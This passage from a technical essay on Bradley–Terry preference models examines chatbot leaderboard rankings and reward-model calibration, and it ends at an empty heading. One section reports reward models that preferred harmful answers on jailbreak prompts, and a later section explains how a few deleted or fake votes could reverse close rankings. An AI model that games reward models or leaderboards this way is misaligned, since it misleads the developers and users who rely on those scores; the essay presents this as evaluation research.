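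Adding formatting terms changed the overall ratings only slightly, and the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985. But many chatbots have similar ratings, so small changes can move them many places in the ranking. Mistral Small 2603 fell from 9th to 33rd of 116 models, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. With length and language added, 36 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

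Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control for length and formatting by default. In a snapshot from 27 July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. These changes are far larger than any that the choice of curve or treatment of ties has produced on Arena.

Arena's style control, introduced in 2024, also adds length and formatting terms to the Bradley–Terry model, and LMArena publishes rankings with and without it. According to Zilinskas and colleagues, the adjustment changed the Arena ranking, but the original analysis couldn't show whether style was a bias or a sign of a better answer. Arena's coefficients aren't directly comparable with those from the French Compar:IA study, because Arena uses relative differences in each feature and the French study uses raw differences.

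The Compar:IA study tested whether adjusted rankings agree better than raw ones with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 matched models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting terms and 0.635 with all the terms. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though every interval for the difference included zero. It slightly raised the correlations with LMArena's rankings, but those intervals also included zero.

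These results don't support treating the adjusted score as a purer measure of ability. Headings or extra detail can make an answer more useful, so if stronger chatbots also format their answers better, the adjustment removes some of what makes them better. An order term doesn't have this problem, because moving an answer from left to right doesn't change its quality. Separating the effect of formatting from the effect of content would take an experiment that changes an answer's formatting and keeps its content the same.

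## Tests on the data that train reward models

Arena data can reveal position effects, near-copy effects and cycles because people compare each chatbot with many others many times. In the preference data that train reward models, annotators usually compare each answer with only one other answer, and only once.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical preference dataset with $N$ answers has only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

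### What single labels leave untested

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, with two answers and one label for each. If every answer had its own free score, the Bradley–Terry model could fit any set of labels perfectly by scoring each chosen answer far above the rejected one. The product rule makes no prediction here, because no three answers form a loop of comparisons, so the labels could not provide evidence against the model.

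A reward model can still make predictions, because its network generalizes from one pair to similar answers in others. But when its predictions are wrong, the cause could be the network, the training, a shortage of data or the noise model.

The product rule can be tested only when annotators compare at least three answers to the same prompt with each other. It places $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ constraints on the win rates of $K$ answers, which is one for three answers and three for four. One vote per pair gives very little evidence of whether the rule holds. In the earlier example with rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, detecting the violation took about 200 votes on each pair.

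Analysts can still look at four things:

- calibration, which needs only one label per pair
- repeated labels on the same pair
- triples of answers to one prompt, with votes on all three pairs
- predictions from models that don't give each answer a single score

An agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite earlier work in which two annotators agreed on 73% of general instruction tasks. That rate could arise if 84% of people preferred the more popular answer in every pair, or if everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Repeated labels can help distinguish these cases. With four annotators per pair, two-against-two splits would occur in 11% of pairs in the first case and 20% in the second. Bradley–Terry can fit both cases because it can match any win rate on a pair that shares no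 responses with other pairs. Repeated labels therefore test a reward model's predictions for individual pairs, but they can test the product rule only if the pairs also form loops.

### Calibration of reward models

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts predictions into bins by predicted win probability, compares each bin's average prediction with its observed win rate, and averages the differences. An error of 0.05 means predictions are off by about 5 percentage points on average.

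Most preference datasets list the chosen answer first, so the first answer always wins, and a correct prediction that it has a 60% chance of winning would look 40 points too low. Shen and colleagues therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed the second time. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, does the same.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early check that plotted accuracy against the score gap between two answers. Reward models trained only on helpfulness votes were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes were slightly under-confident: the higher-scored answer won a little more often than predicted. The researchers concluded that the scores accurately reflect win probabilities,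 at least on data like the training data. They also expected diminishing returns from training a chatbot to raise its score, because increasing an answer's lead from 0 to 1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

Shen and colleagues found much worse calibration on the machine-made preferences in UltraFeedback. The calibration error was 0.183 with the original training labels and 0.086 after they flipped 30% of those labels at random. Flipping a share $q$ of labels turns a win rate $p$ into

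$$q + (1-2q)\,p,$$

so with 30% flipped, a 90% preference looks like 66%. This is the same formula as a lapse rate of 60%. It pulls every prediction toward even odds, so the improvement suggests that the original model was badly over-confident. The flips preserve the order of the two answers, and the reward models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the base model.

Newer work often rescales the scores before measuring calibration. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on real user interactions with ordinal regression, a loss for ordered ratings, instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. It reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the "Normal" part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark. It first fitted the curve $\sigma(a\Delta+b)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap, to half of the pairs and then measured the error on the other half. This step, known as Platt scaling,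 can correct over-confidence by adjusting $a$ alone, so the result doesn't show that the raw scores were calibrated. It does show that a logistic curve fits the pooled pairs well, even for a model trained without the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant $b$ has no counterpart in Bradley–Terry, where two equal scores must give even odds.

### How much calibration shows about the formula

A reward model is well calibrated if, among all pairs with the same predicted probability, the first answer wins about as often as predicted. Such a model can still be wrong about every pair. If every annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal scores and predicts 50% for each pair. When each pair appears in both orders, the first answer wins half the time, so the calibration error is zero. But the true probability for each pair is 0% or 100%, and no model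 that gives each answer a single score can represent these preferences.

Good calibration is also weak evidence about the shape of the noise. If all the score gaps were 10% too large, shrinking them would lower the training loss, so training tends to remove this error on data similar to the training data. A network trained with the normal curve instead of the logistic curve would assign different scores and could pass the same calibration check.

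Poor calibration isn't strong evidence against Bradley–Terry. A reward model can be over-confident because it was trained for too long on too few pairs, or because it was tested on unfamiliar prompts. If multiplying all the scores by one constant removes the error, the Bradley–Terry formula didn't cause it.

Stricter checks test calibration within groups of pairs or on rankings of more than two answers. A model could be calibrated overall while being too cautious about pairs from the same chatbot and too confident about the rest. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) defines calibration for whole rankings of several answers and for parts of those rankings, and applies both definitions to reward models. Under Luce's axiom, three answers with odds of 9 to 3 to 1 are ranked in that order with probability $\tfrac{9}{13}\times\tfrac{3}{4}$, or 52%. As with the earlier best-of-three choices,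 correlated noise can change this probability without changing any pairwise rate, so a model could be calibrated on every pair but miscalibrated on triples.

### Comparisons with other preference models

A test that isolates the noise model would train one network twice on the same pairs, changing only the formula that turns its outputs into win probabilities. Published comparisons usually change more. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang and colleagues) added an ordinary score to that model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) added a small network on top of an already trained Bradley–Terry reward model. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* predicts a probability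 for each possible rating of an answer.

| Alternative | Baseline | Benchmark result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference model, Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry, same base model and about 80,000 pairs | RewardBench: 74.85% to 82.29% | New output layers, bounded scores |
| General preference model, Llama 3.1 8B | Same as above | RewardBench: 90.56% to 91.90% | Same as above |
| Score plus cycle term, Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry and the general preference model | RewardBench 2: gain of 1.23% | New output layers, clipped scores |
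| Energy-based layer | The Bradley–Terry model underneath | RMB: 42.66 to 45.98 | Extra network, about a quarter of pairs removed |
| Ordinal ratings, Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek's 27B Bradley–Terry model | Average of three benchmarks: 64.3 to 68.5 | Different base model and size |

RewardBench and similar benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. If each answer appears in only one pair, giving each answer a single score could order every pair correctly, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that preferences contain cycles.

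The general preference model's gain may also come simply from a limit on how confident the model can be. Zhang and colleagues scale each answer's list of numbers to length 1. With two numbers per answer, this caps the log-odds at a level that depends only on the prompt, whereas plain Bradley–Terry has no cap. The two-number version scored 80.33% with Gemma and 91.37% with Llama, most of the way to the best results. The longer lists that did best were chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself, which slightly inflates those scores.

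The gains were also uneven. With Gemma, accuracy on chat prompts rose from 67% to 80%, while accuracy on safety prompts fell slightly. With Llama, the version with the best average scored about one point lower than Bradley–Terry on reasoning. A general flaw in the Bradley–Terry formula would probably show up in more of the categories.

Zhang and colleagues also built data with deliberate cycles, using UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. One quality decided the comparison between A and B, another decided B against C, and a third decided C against A. The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50–63%. Bradley–Terry can't represent cycles, so it was bound to fail. The experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences form them.

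Lochab and Zhang's method changes even more. They scored every pair with the trained Bradley–Terry model and removed the roughly 25% whose scores contradicted the label. They then added a little noise to the remaining scores and trained the extra network to distinguish them from random nearby scores. To score an answer, the finished system adjusts the original score until it finds the value that the extra network rates most plausible. If the original score is below −2 or above 2, the system starts from a random value within that range instead.

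The extra network therefore learns from the old model's scores, not directly from the votes. Removing the disagreements also discards information about how close two answers are. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, dropping the other 25% of labels makes the preference look unanimous. The largest gain in accuracy was on pairs that test harmlessness, from 52.1% to 58.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the baseline had barely learned that task.

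The ordinal model had a higher average than DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model across three benchmarks, but only because of RMB, where it scored 75.6 against 57.9. The Bradley–Terry model did better on the other two, with 68.3 against 63.9 on PPE-P and 66.7 against 66.1 on PPE-C. The average leaves out RewardBench, which the researchers consider contaminated because its test material has leaked into training data. The two models also used different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rating distributions.

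### Classification in place of comparison

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative that drops the comparison from the loss. A classifier looks at one answer at a time and learns to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. With a score $r$ for each answer, a loss of this kind is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c \mid x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

If the classifier gives the chosen answer a positive score and the rejected one a negative score, it has ordered the pair correctly. The rate of wrongly ordered pairs therefore can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected answers.

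Raising the scores of both answers to a prompt by the same amount changes the classifier's loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss. If both answers are excellent, the classifier is still trained to score the rejected one below zero. It might then learn that excellent answers of that kind are bad, unless other pairs correct the mistake.

Sun and colleagues' experiments cover six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, with more than 12,000 runs. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is sound but not necessary, and that classification is an effective alternative. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true scores will do. This holds when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, but not for most reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap between scores also matters.

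### Votes that answer different questions

Pooling votes from different annotators is a more serious problem for reward models than the shape of the curve. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks answers by their average win rate.

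In Anthropic's HH data, annotators chose the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model isn't given the instruction that applied. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer complies while the other refuses. If the compliant answer gets 90% of the helpfulness votes and 5% of the harmlessness votes, it gets 47.5% of the votes in an even mixture. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers nearly equal scores, although the two groups of votes strongly favour opposite answers.

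Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
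|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Rating distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Rating distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows are for reward models that predict a range of values for each answer. The version that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ uses Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each answer. The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted values, so an answer that some voters strongly oppose gets a low score.

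Without the cautious rule, both richer models preferred the harmful answer more often than plain Bradley–Terry did, so the improvement came from how the researchers used the predicted spread. Even the best cautious model chose the harmful answer more than three times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness votes, though that model was useless for judging helpfulness.

The predicted spread also gives a measure of hidden context:

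$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means that the answer's text accounts for nearly all the variation in value. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpful data, 0.77 on the harmless data and 0.53 on the mixture. The rating-distribution model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. Random noise also lowers $r^2$, so a value below 1 isn't evidence of hidden context by itself. The lower $r^2$ on the mixture is better evidence, because the mixture contains the same kinds of votes as its parts.

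The HH data is an unusually clear case because two sets of instructions created the conflict. Most datasets have no record of the hidden context, and their annotators may differ less.

### Near-copies in summarization and MultiPref data

Votes between related chatbots on Arena are more decisive than other votes. Reward models often learn from two answers sampled from the same chatbot, which is an even closer match. If votes on these pairs are also more decisive, using a single scale for all pairs would misstate the gaps between answers.

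Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect by estimating decisiveness multipliers from the summarization comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. The data suits the test because people compared several summaries of the same post, making 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts, or about eight per post. The model gave each summary a hidden quality that stayed the same across comparisons. It also let quality vary more within some sources than within others, so that a source with uneven summaries wouldn't be mistaken for one that produces decisive votes.

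| Pair of summaries | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one model | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.24 |
| Two versions of one model | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| Two sizes of one model | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Two model families | 1.04 | 0.97 to 1.14 |

Comparisons between a human-written summary and a model's summary have a multiplier of 1 by definition. The estimate of 1.17 resembles the Arena effect but isn't very robust. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the training data alone, they got 1.02 (interval 0.94 to 1.08), and the validation data alone gave 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18). A pooled estimate is not usually higher than the estimates from both of its parts, which suggests that 1.17 depends on details of the model.

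Other checks point the same way. The calculation averages over random draws of each summary's quality. Increasing the draws from 128 to 1,024 raised the multiplier for summaries from two model families to 1.15, almost the same as the 1.16 for two summaries from one model. Votes between more similar summaries were less decisive, the reverse of the Arena pattern. In simulated data with known multipliers, the method's estimates were off by up to 0.08 on the log scale, half the size of the estimated effect. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

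MultiPref covers only six models, but it pairs them at random, which rules out the selection effects that can influence Arena votes. Each combination of models appears about 500 times, and four people judged each pair of answers. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.47 for two sizes of one model, but the interval runs from 0.83 to 2.37. For models from the same lab, they estimated 1.11, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.31. The data include only one pair of sizes and two pairs from the same lab, so one unusual model could produce either figure.

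The multiplier for the pair of sizes also differed by type of annotator, at 1.81 for crowdworkers' votes and 1.14 for experts' votes. Like the Arena estimates, these estimates pool many prompts, so even a precise one wouldn't show that a reward model's scale is wrong.

### Effects on chosen answers and trained models

Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, a task in which only the order of the scores matters. Lochab and Zhang's extra layer raised the benchmark score for this task from 36.8 to 39.4 on harmlessness and from 33.1 to 33.4 on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious ranking changed the preferred answer on many jailbreak prompts, but they didn't train a chatbot with it.

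Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. A common objective rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y \mid x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose it is equally likely to give either of two answers, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A score gap of 1 makes the trained chatbot choose the better answer 88% of the time, and a gap of 2 makes it 98%. Both reward models rank the answers identically, but the second produces a less varied chatbot. A multiplier of 1.17 would have a much smaller effect, raising 88% to 91%.

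Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each kind of preference model and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They used two training methods, SPPO and their own GPO, and preference models of two sizes. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's liking for long answers. These are the results after three rounds of training, with Bradley–Terry before the slash and the general preference model after it:

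| Preference model size and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

The chatbot trained with the general preference model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons across the three rounds, and the paper emphasises this result. But its answers were also longer in all 12, and its length-controlled win rate was lower in 10. Changing the preference model mostly made the chatbot more verbose, and there is only weak evidence that it improved the answers.

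Cycles probably weren't responsible for the change. GPO training samples several answers to a prompt and reduces each to a single score, its average log-odds against all of them. If three answers form an even cycle, each scores zero, so training treats them as equally good, just as Bradley–Terry would.

Huang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of up to 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for their combination of scores and cycles, above SPPO baselines that used either component alone. They also replaced SPPO with a training method that starts with the ordinary scores and gradually adds the cycle term, so the gain could come from that schedule, the preference model or both.

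## When a wrong noise model changes the ranking

Readers of a leaderboard mostly care about the order of the chatbots. Arena votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but a model with the wrong formula can still rank every item correctly. Whether it does depends on how the true win rates differ from the formula's predictions and on how often each pair is compared.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

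Suppose item $i$ truly beats item $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, and a share $q_{ij}$ of all votes compares those two. As votes accumulate, the average log loss of a set of scores $s$ approaches

$$\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\Big[H(P_{ij}) + D\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, $H$, is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the truth is $P$:

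$$D(P\,\|\,p) = P\ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the prediction is exact. The scores affect only the divergence term, so maximum likelihood ends up with the scores that minimize the weighted average divergence from the truth. In this sense, it finds the closest Bradley–Terry model.

If the Bradley–Terry formula is true, one set of scores makes every divergence zero, so the weights $q_{ij}$ don't affect the final answer. Extra votes on a pair only make the estimates more precise. If the formula is false, no scores can make every divergence zero, and the best fit has large errors on rare pairs because that avoids small ones on common pairs. A site's ranking then depends partly on which chatbots it chooses to pair.

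When the noise model is wrong, collecting more votes narrows the confidence intervals around the scores from its best fit, but those scores may still be in the wrong order.

### Equal comparison gives the win-rate ranking

Tang and colleagues prove that the order is easy to describe when all pairs meet equally often. The proof starts from the condition that holds at the best fit, where each item's expected wins equal its fitted wins:

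$$\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

Now add one half to both sides, as if each item also met itself and won half the time. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the right-hand side becomes

$$f(s_i), \qquad f(x)=\sum_{j}\sigma(x-s_j),$$

where the sum includes every item. The function $f$ is the same for all items and always rises. One item therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

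The proof does not depend on where the true rates come from. They could include lapses, correlated noise or cycles, and the Bradley–Terry order would still match the win-rate order. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result for reward models trained on mixed votes has the same form.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, the win-rate order is also the correct one, because a better item does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The fitted win probabilities can still be far off. Suppose that among six chatbots, the better of any two wins 60% of the time, however far apart they are in the ranking. With every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gets the order right but gives the first chatbot a 66% chance against the last and only a 53% chance against the second.

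The theorem also covers sites that show some items more often than others, provided that each pair's frequency is the product of the two items' popularities. Tang and colleagues' proof lets an item meet itself, which never happens on a real site. Without those meetings, the fit ranks items by

$$w_i - q_i\big(w_i-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the item's win rate and $q_i$ its popularity. A chatbot with a 60% win rate and 2% of the appearances counts as 59.8%, so the correction matters only in small pools.

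Replacing the logistic curve with a probit curve can change the order of two nearly level items, even when all pairs meet equally often, because a probit fit, unlike a logistic fit, doesn't match each item's total wins. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 70% and B beats C 90%. A and B have equal win rates, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. Probit gives more weight to errors on lopsided pairs, so it puts B about 5 Elo points ahead.

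### A reversal caused by pairing

If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90%, and A beats C 60%, weak transitivity holds with the order A, B, C. Strong transitivity fails because it would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

When every pair is compared equally often, A's two win rates add up to 1.15 and B's to 1.35, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. B leads A by 0.29 in log-odds, or 51 Elo points, although it loses to A more often than it wins. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a chatbot can beat every other one and still not come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking.

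The result changes if A and B meet more often than the other pairs:

| Votes on A against B, relative to each other pair | First place | Lead in log-odds | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | B | 0.29 | 51 |
| Twice as many | B | 0.08 | 15 |
| Three times as many | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times as many | A | 0.135 | 23 |
| Nearly all votes | A | 0.20 | 35 |

If A meets each other opponent as often as B does, whichever has more total wins gets the higher score. A gains an average of 0.10 wins on B each time they meet, and B averages 0.30 more wins than A per meeting with C. Three meetings between A and B therefore cancel one meeting each with C, which is why the ranking switches at three.

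This error can't be detected from confidence intervals. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 points on B's 51-point lead, so a leaderboard would report B as clearly better than A. With 10,000 votes on each pair, the margin would shrink to 6 points.

In this example, the best equal-comparison fit loses 39 millinats per vote compared with the true rates, about fifty times the 0.8 millinats estimated for the 2024 Arena votes. Reversals on Arena should therefore mostly involve chatbots with close scores.

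### Strong transitivity isn't enough

Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which strong transitivity holds and the order is still wrong. Player 1 is the best and player 5 the worst:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Player 2 | 1% | | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Player 3 | 1% | 40% | | 60% | 99% |
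| Player 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | | 51% |
| Player 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | |

Only four of the ten pairs meet, all equally often: players 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5. With unlimited data, the fitted scores for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, which ranks player 3 above player 2.

The four win rates determine the scores. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, which puts it 4.60 above player 5 in log-odds. Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but they never meet, so its score comes from its 70% win rate against player 4. Player 4 is about level with player 5, so this puts player 2 only 0.89 above player 5. The fit therefore puts player 3 about 644 Elo points ahead of player 2 and implies that it would beat player 2 98% of the time, although the true rate is 40%.

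No test of fit could reveal this error. The four pairs form no loop, so the product rule doesn't constrain their win rates, and the scores reproduce all four observed rates exactly. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and computed intervals by resampling them 100 times, as Chatbot Arena did. The intervals for player 2 (0.72 to 1.17) and player 3 (4.18 to 4.68) did not overlap, so the wrong order looked certain.

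If players 2 and 3 also play each other, as often as the other pairs do, player 3's mistaken lead falls from 644 Elo points to about 7. A small lead remains because the fit also uses the indirect comparison through players 4 and 5.

The examples and the theorem together give these conditions:

| True win rates | All pairs meet equally often | Some pairs meet more often |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Bradley–Terry | Order correct | Order correct |
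| Satisfy strong transitivity only | Order correct | Order can be wrong |
| Satisfy weak transitivity only | Order can be wrong | Order can be wrong |
| Contain a majority cycle | No order fits every majority | No order fits every majority |

### Pairing and entrants on Arena

Arena pairs chatbots of similar strength more often than others, so its raw votes don't meet the theorem's condition. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by the probability of drawing its pair. In the example with A, B and C, this weighting would give B a lead of 51 points however often A and B met. It makes the ranking independent of the pairing policy, but it still gives the win-rate order, which puts B above A.

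The weighting can't correct for pairs that were never compared. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* analysed votes covering 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of chatbots, or 42%. Many of the missing pairs probably involve an old chatbot and one added after it was removed. Weighting also makes the votes on rare pairs very influential. If one pair has 1,000 votes and another has 10, each vote on the second pair counts a hundred times as much.

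The list of entrants also affects a win-rate ranking. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a developer enters five more copies of B. A beats each copy 55% of the time, and the copies each win half their comparisons with one another. If every pair is compared equally often, A's average win rate is now 55.7% and B's is 55.0%, so A moves into first place although no chatbot has changed. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, adding copies would not change the order.

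Khalaf and colleagues list this sensitivity to clones as a basic flaw in Bradley–Terry rankings. Arena has many families of nearly identical chatbots, but whether they have changed the order of other chatbots depends on how far the true win rates are from those the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

The errors on different pairs should partly cancel for a chatbot that meets many rivals. The overdispersion in the 2024 votes implies a typical error of about 14 Elo points per pair. If these errors were independent, a chatbot that met 50 rivals equally often would have a score error of about $14/\sqrt{50}$, or 2 Elo points. With only five rivals, the error would be about 6 points. The score of a newly released chatbot that has mostly met its predecessor and a few top rivals therefore depends more on the choice of opponents.

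### Measured changes in leaderboard order

Bakshi and colleagues measured how much the Arena ranking changes when the rating model allows votes between related chatbots to be more decisive. On the 2024 votes, the scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. The correlation between the old and new ranks was 0.9999, and no chatbot moved more than three places under Arena's ranking method. No two versions or sizes of the same chatbot swapped places.

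These changes are small partly because most votes are between unrelated chatbots and a multiplier never changes which of two relatives is ahead. The correction can change the order only by changing how much votes between relatives contribute to each chatbot's score.

The correction for the 2025 release was different, and was based on how similar the answers are in wording, formatting and length. It moved some chatbots by up to 21 Elo points, with the largest changes for those whose answers are least like the other chatbots' answers. Votes on such chatbots are less decisive, so the same win rate implies a larger rating gap. For example, if a chatbot's multiplier averages 0.85, a 100-point lead becomes about 118 points. Because the correction changed along with the data, the difference between 8 and 21 points doesn't show that Bradley–Terry fitted the newer votes worse.

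Ameli and colleagues compared 30 ranking models. The top chatbots kept nearly the same positions under every model, while the lower ranks varied more. When they grouped the models by how similar their rankings were, the main division was between models that let the amount of noise vary between chatbots and models that don't. How a model treated ties affected the order less.

Unequal noise can plausibly change the ranking. If voters' impressions of a chatbot are unusually variable, its win rates are closer to 50%, and a model that allows for unequal noise compensates by moving its score further from its opponents' scores. That score estimates average perceived quality, not how often the chatbot wins. Differences in ranking don't show which model is right. Predictions of held-out votes are a better guide, and Ameli and colleagues found that adding parameters for covariance or ties improved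 these predictions at first, with diminishing returns beyond a certain number.

In Tang and colleagues' simulations, the systems that predicted results better also tended to put fewer pairs in the wrong order. But they drew pairs uniformly at random in the simulations where they compared the orders, so those simulations don't test the kind of uneven pairing that caused the error with five players.

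The systems predicted almost equally well on Arena, so there is little reason to expect any of them to rank the chatbots much better than the others. Choices other than the system can change a ranking much more. For example, adjusting for style on Compar:IA moved one chatbot 48 places.

### Sampling error and a few missing votes

These changes can be compared with sampling error. In the 2024 data, Bakshi and colleagues had about 1.14 million votes that named a winner, or about 17,700 per chatbot. If the opponents' scores are known, a typical chatbot's 95% margin of error is about 5 Elo points, or 7 after allowing for overdispersion. The average correction of 2.2 points is well within that margin, and the largest is about equal to it. In the 2025 release, if 65% of the votes named a winner, the margin is about 12 points, so a change of 21 points is more than sampling error alone would usually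 produce.

With the 1,000 votes that Arena requires for a listing, a new chatbot's score has a margin of error of about 22 points, even if none of the votes are ties. The noise model is a minor concern at that stage. It matters relatively more as votes accumulate, because sampling error shrinks but the error from a wrong noise model doesn't.

A leaderboard can also be sensitive to a handful of votes chosen for their effect. Suppose two chatbots have $n$ votes each, nearly all against opponents of similar strength. Deleting one win changes the winner's score by about

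$$\frac{1-p}{n\,p(1-p)} = \frac{0.5}{n/4} = \frac{2}{n}$$

in log-odds, where $p$ is the fitted probability of winning, here one half. If the deleted vote was a win over the other chatbot, that chatbot's score also rises by $2/n$, so the gap narrows by $4/n$. With 20,000 votes each, a lead of 2 Elo points disappears after about 58 such deletions. If there are 129 chatbots with 20,000 votes each, that is 0.0045% of all votes.

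A lead of 2 points is well within sampling error, so its fragility isn't surprising. Leads that just reach statistical significance can also be reversed by a small number of votes:

| Votes per chatbot | Smallest significant lead, in Elo points | Wins over the rival to delete | Share of the two chatbots' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 44 | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 14 | 98 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 6.8 | 196 | 0.5% |
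| 80,000 | 3.4 | 392 | 0.25% |

The number of deletions needed grows with the square root of the number of votes, so their share of the votes shrinks as a leaderboard grows. If the two chatbots haven't met often enough to supply these votes, deleting the leader's wins over others and the rival's losses to others has half the effect per vote. Deleting upsets has more effect. Deleting a win that had a predicted probability of only 10% moves the winner's score 1.8 times as much as deleting a win in an even match.

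A ranking can be sensitive to a few chosen votes even when every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so this sensitivity isn't evidence of misfit. Deleting 196 of the two chatbots' 40,000 votes at random would change their gap by only about 7% of its standard error. The effect of deleting chosen votes is relevant to manipulation, because adding fake wins for the rival has nearly the same effect as deleting the leader's wins. An operator worried about the order of two close chatbots should therefore check for coordinated votes as well as try another noise model.

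### Voters who want different things

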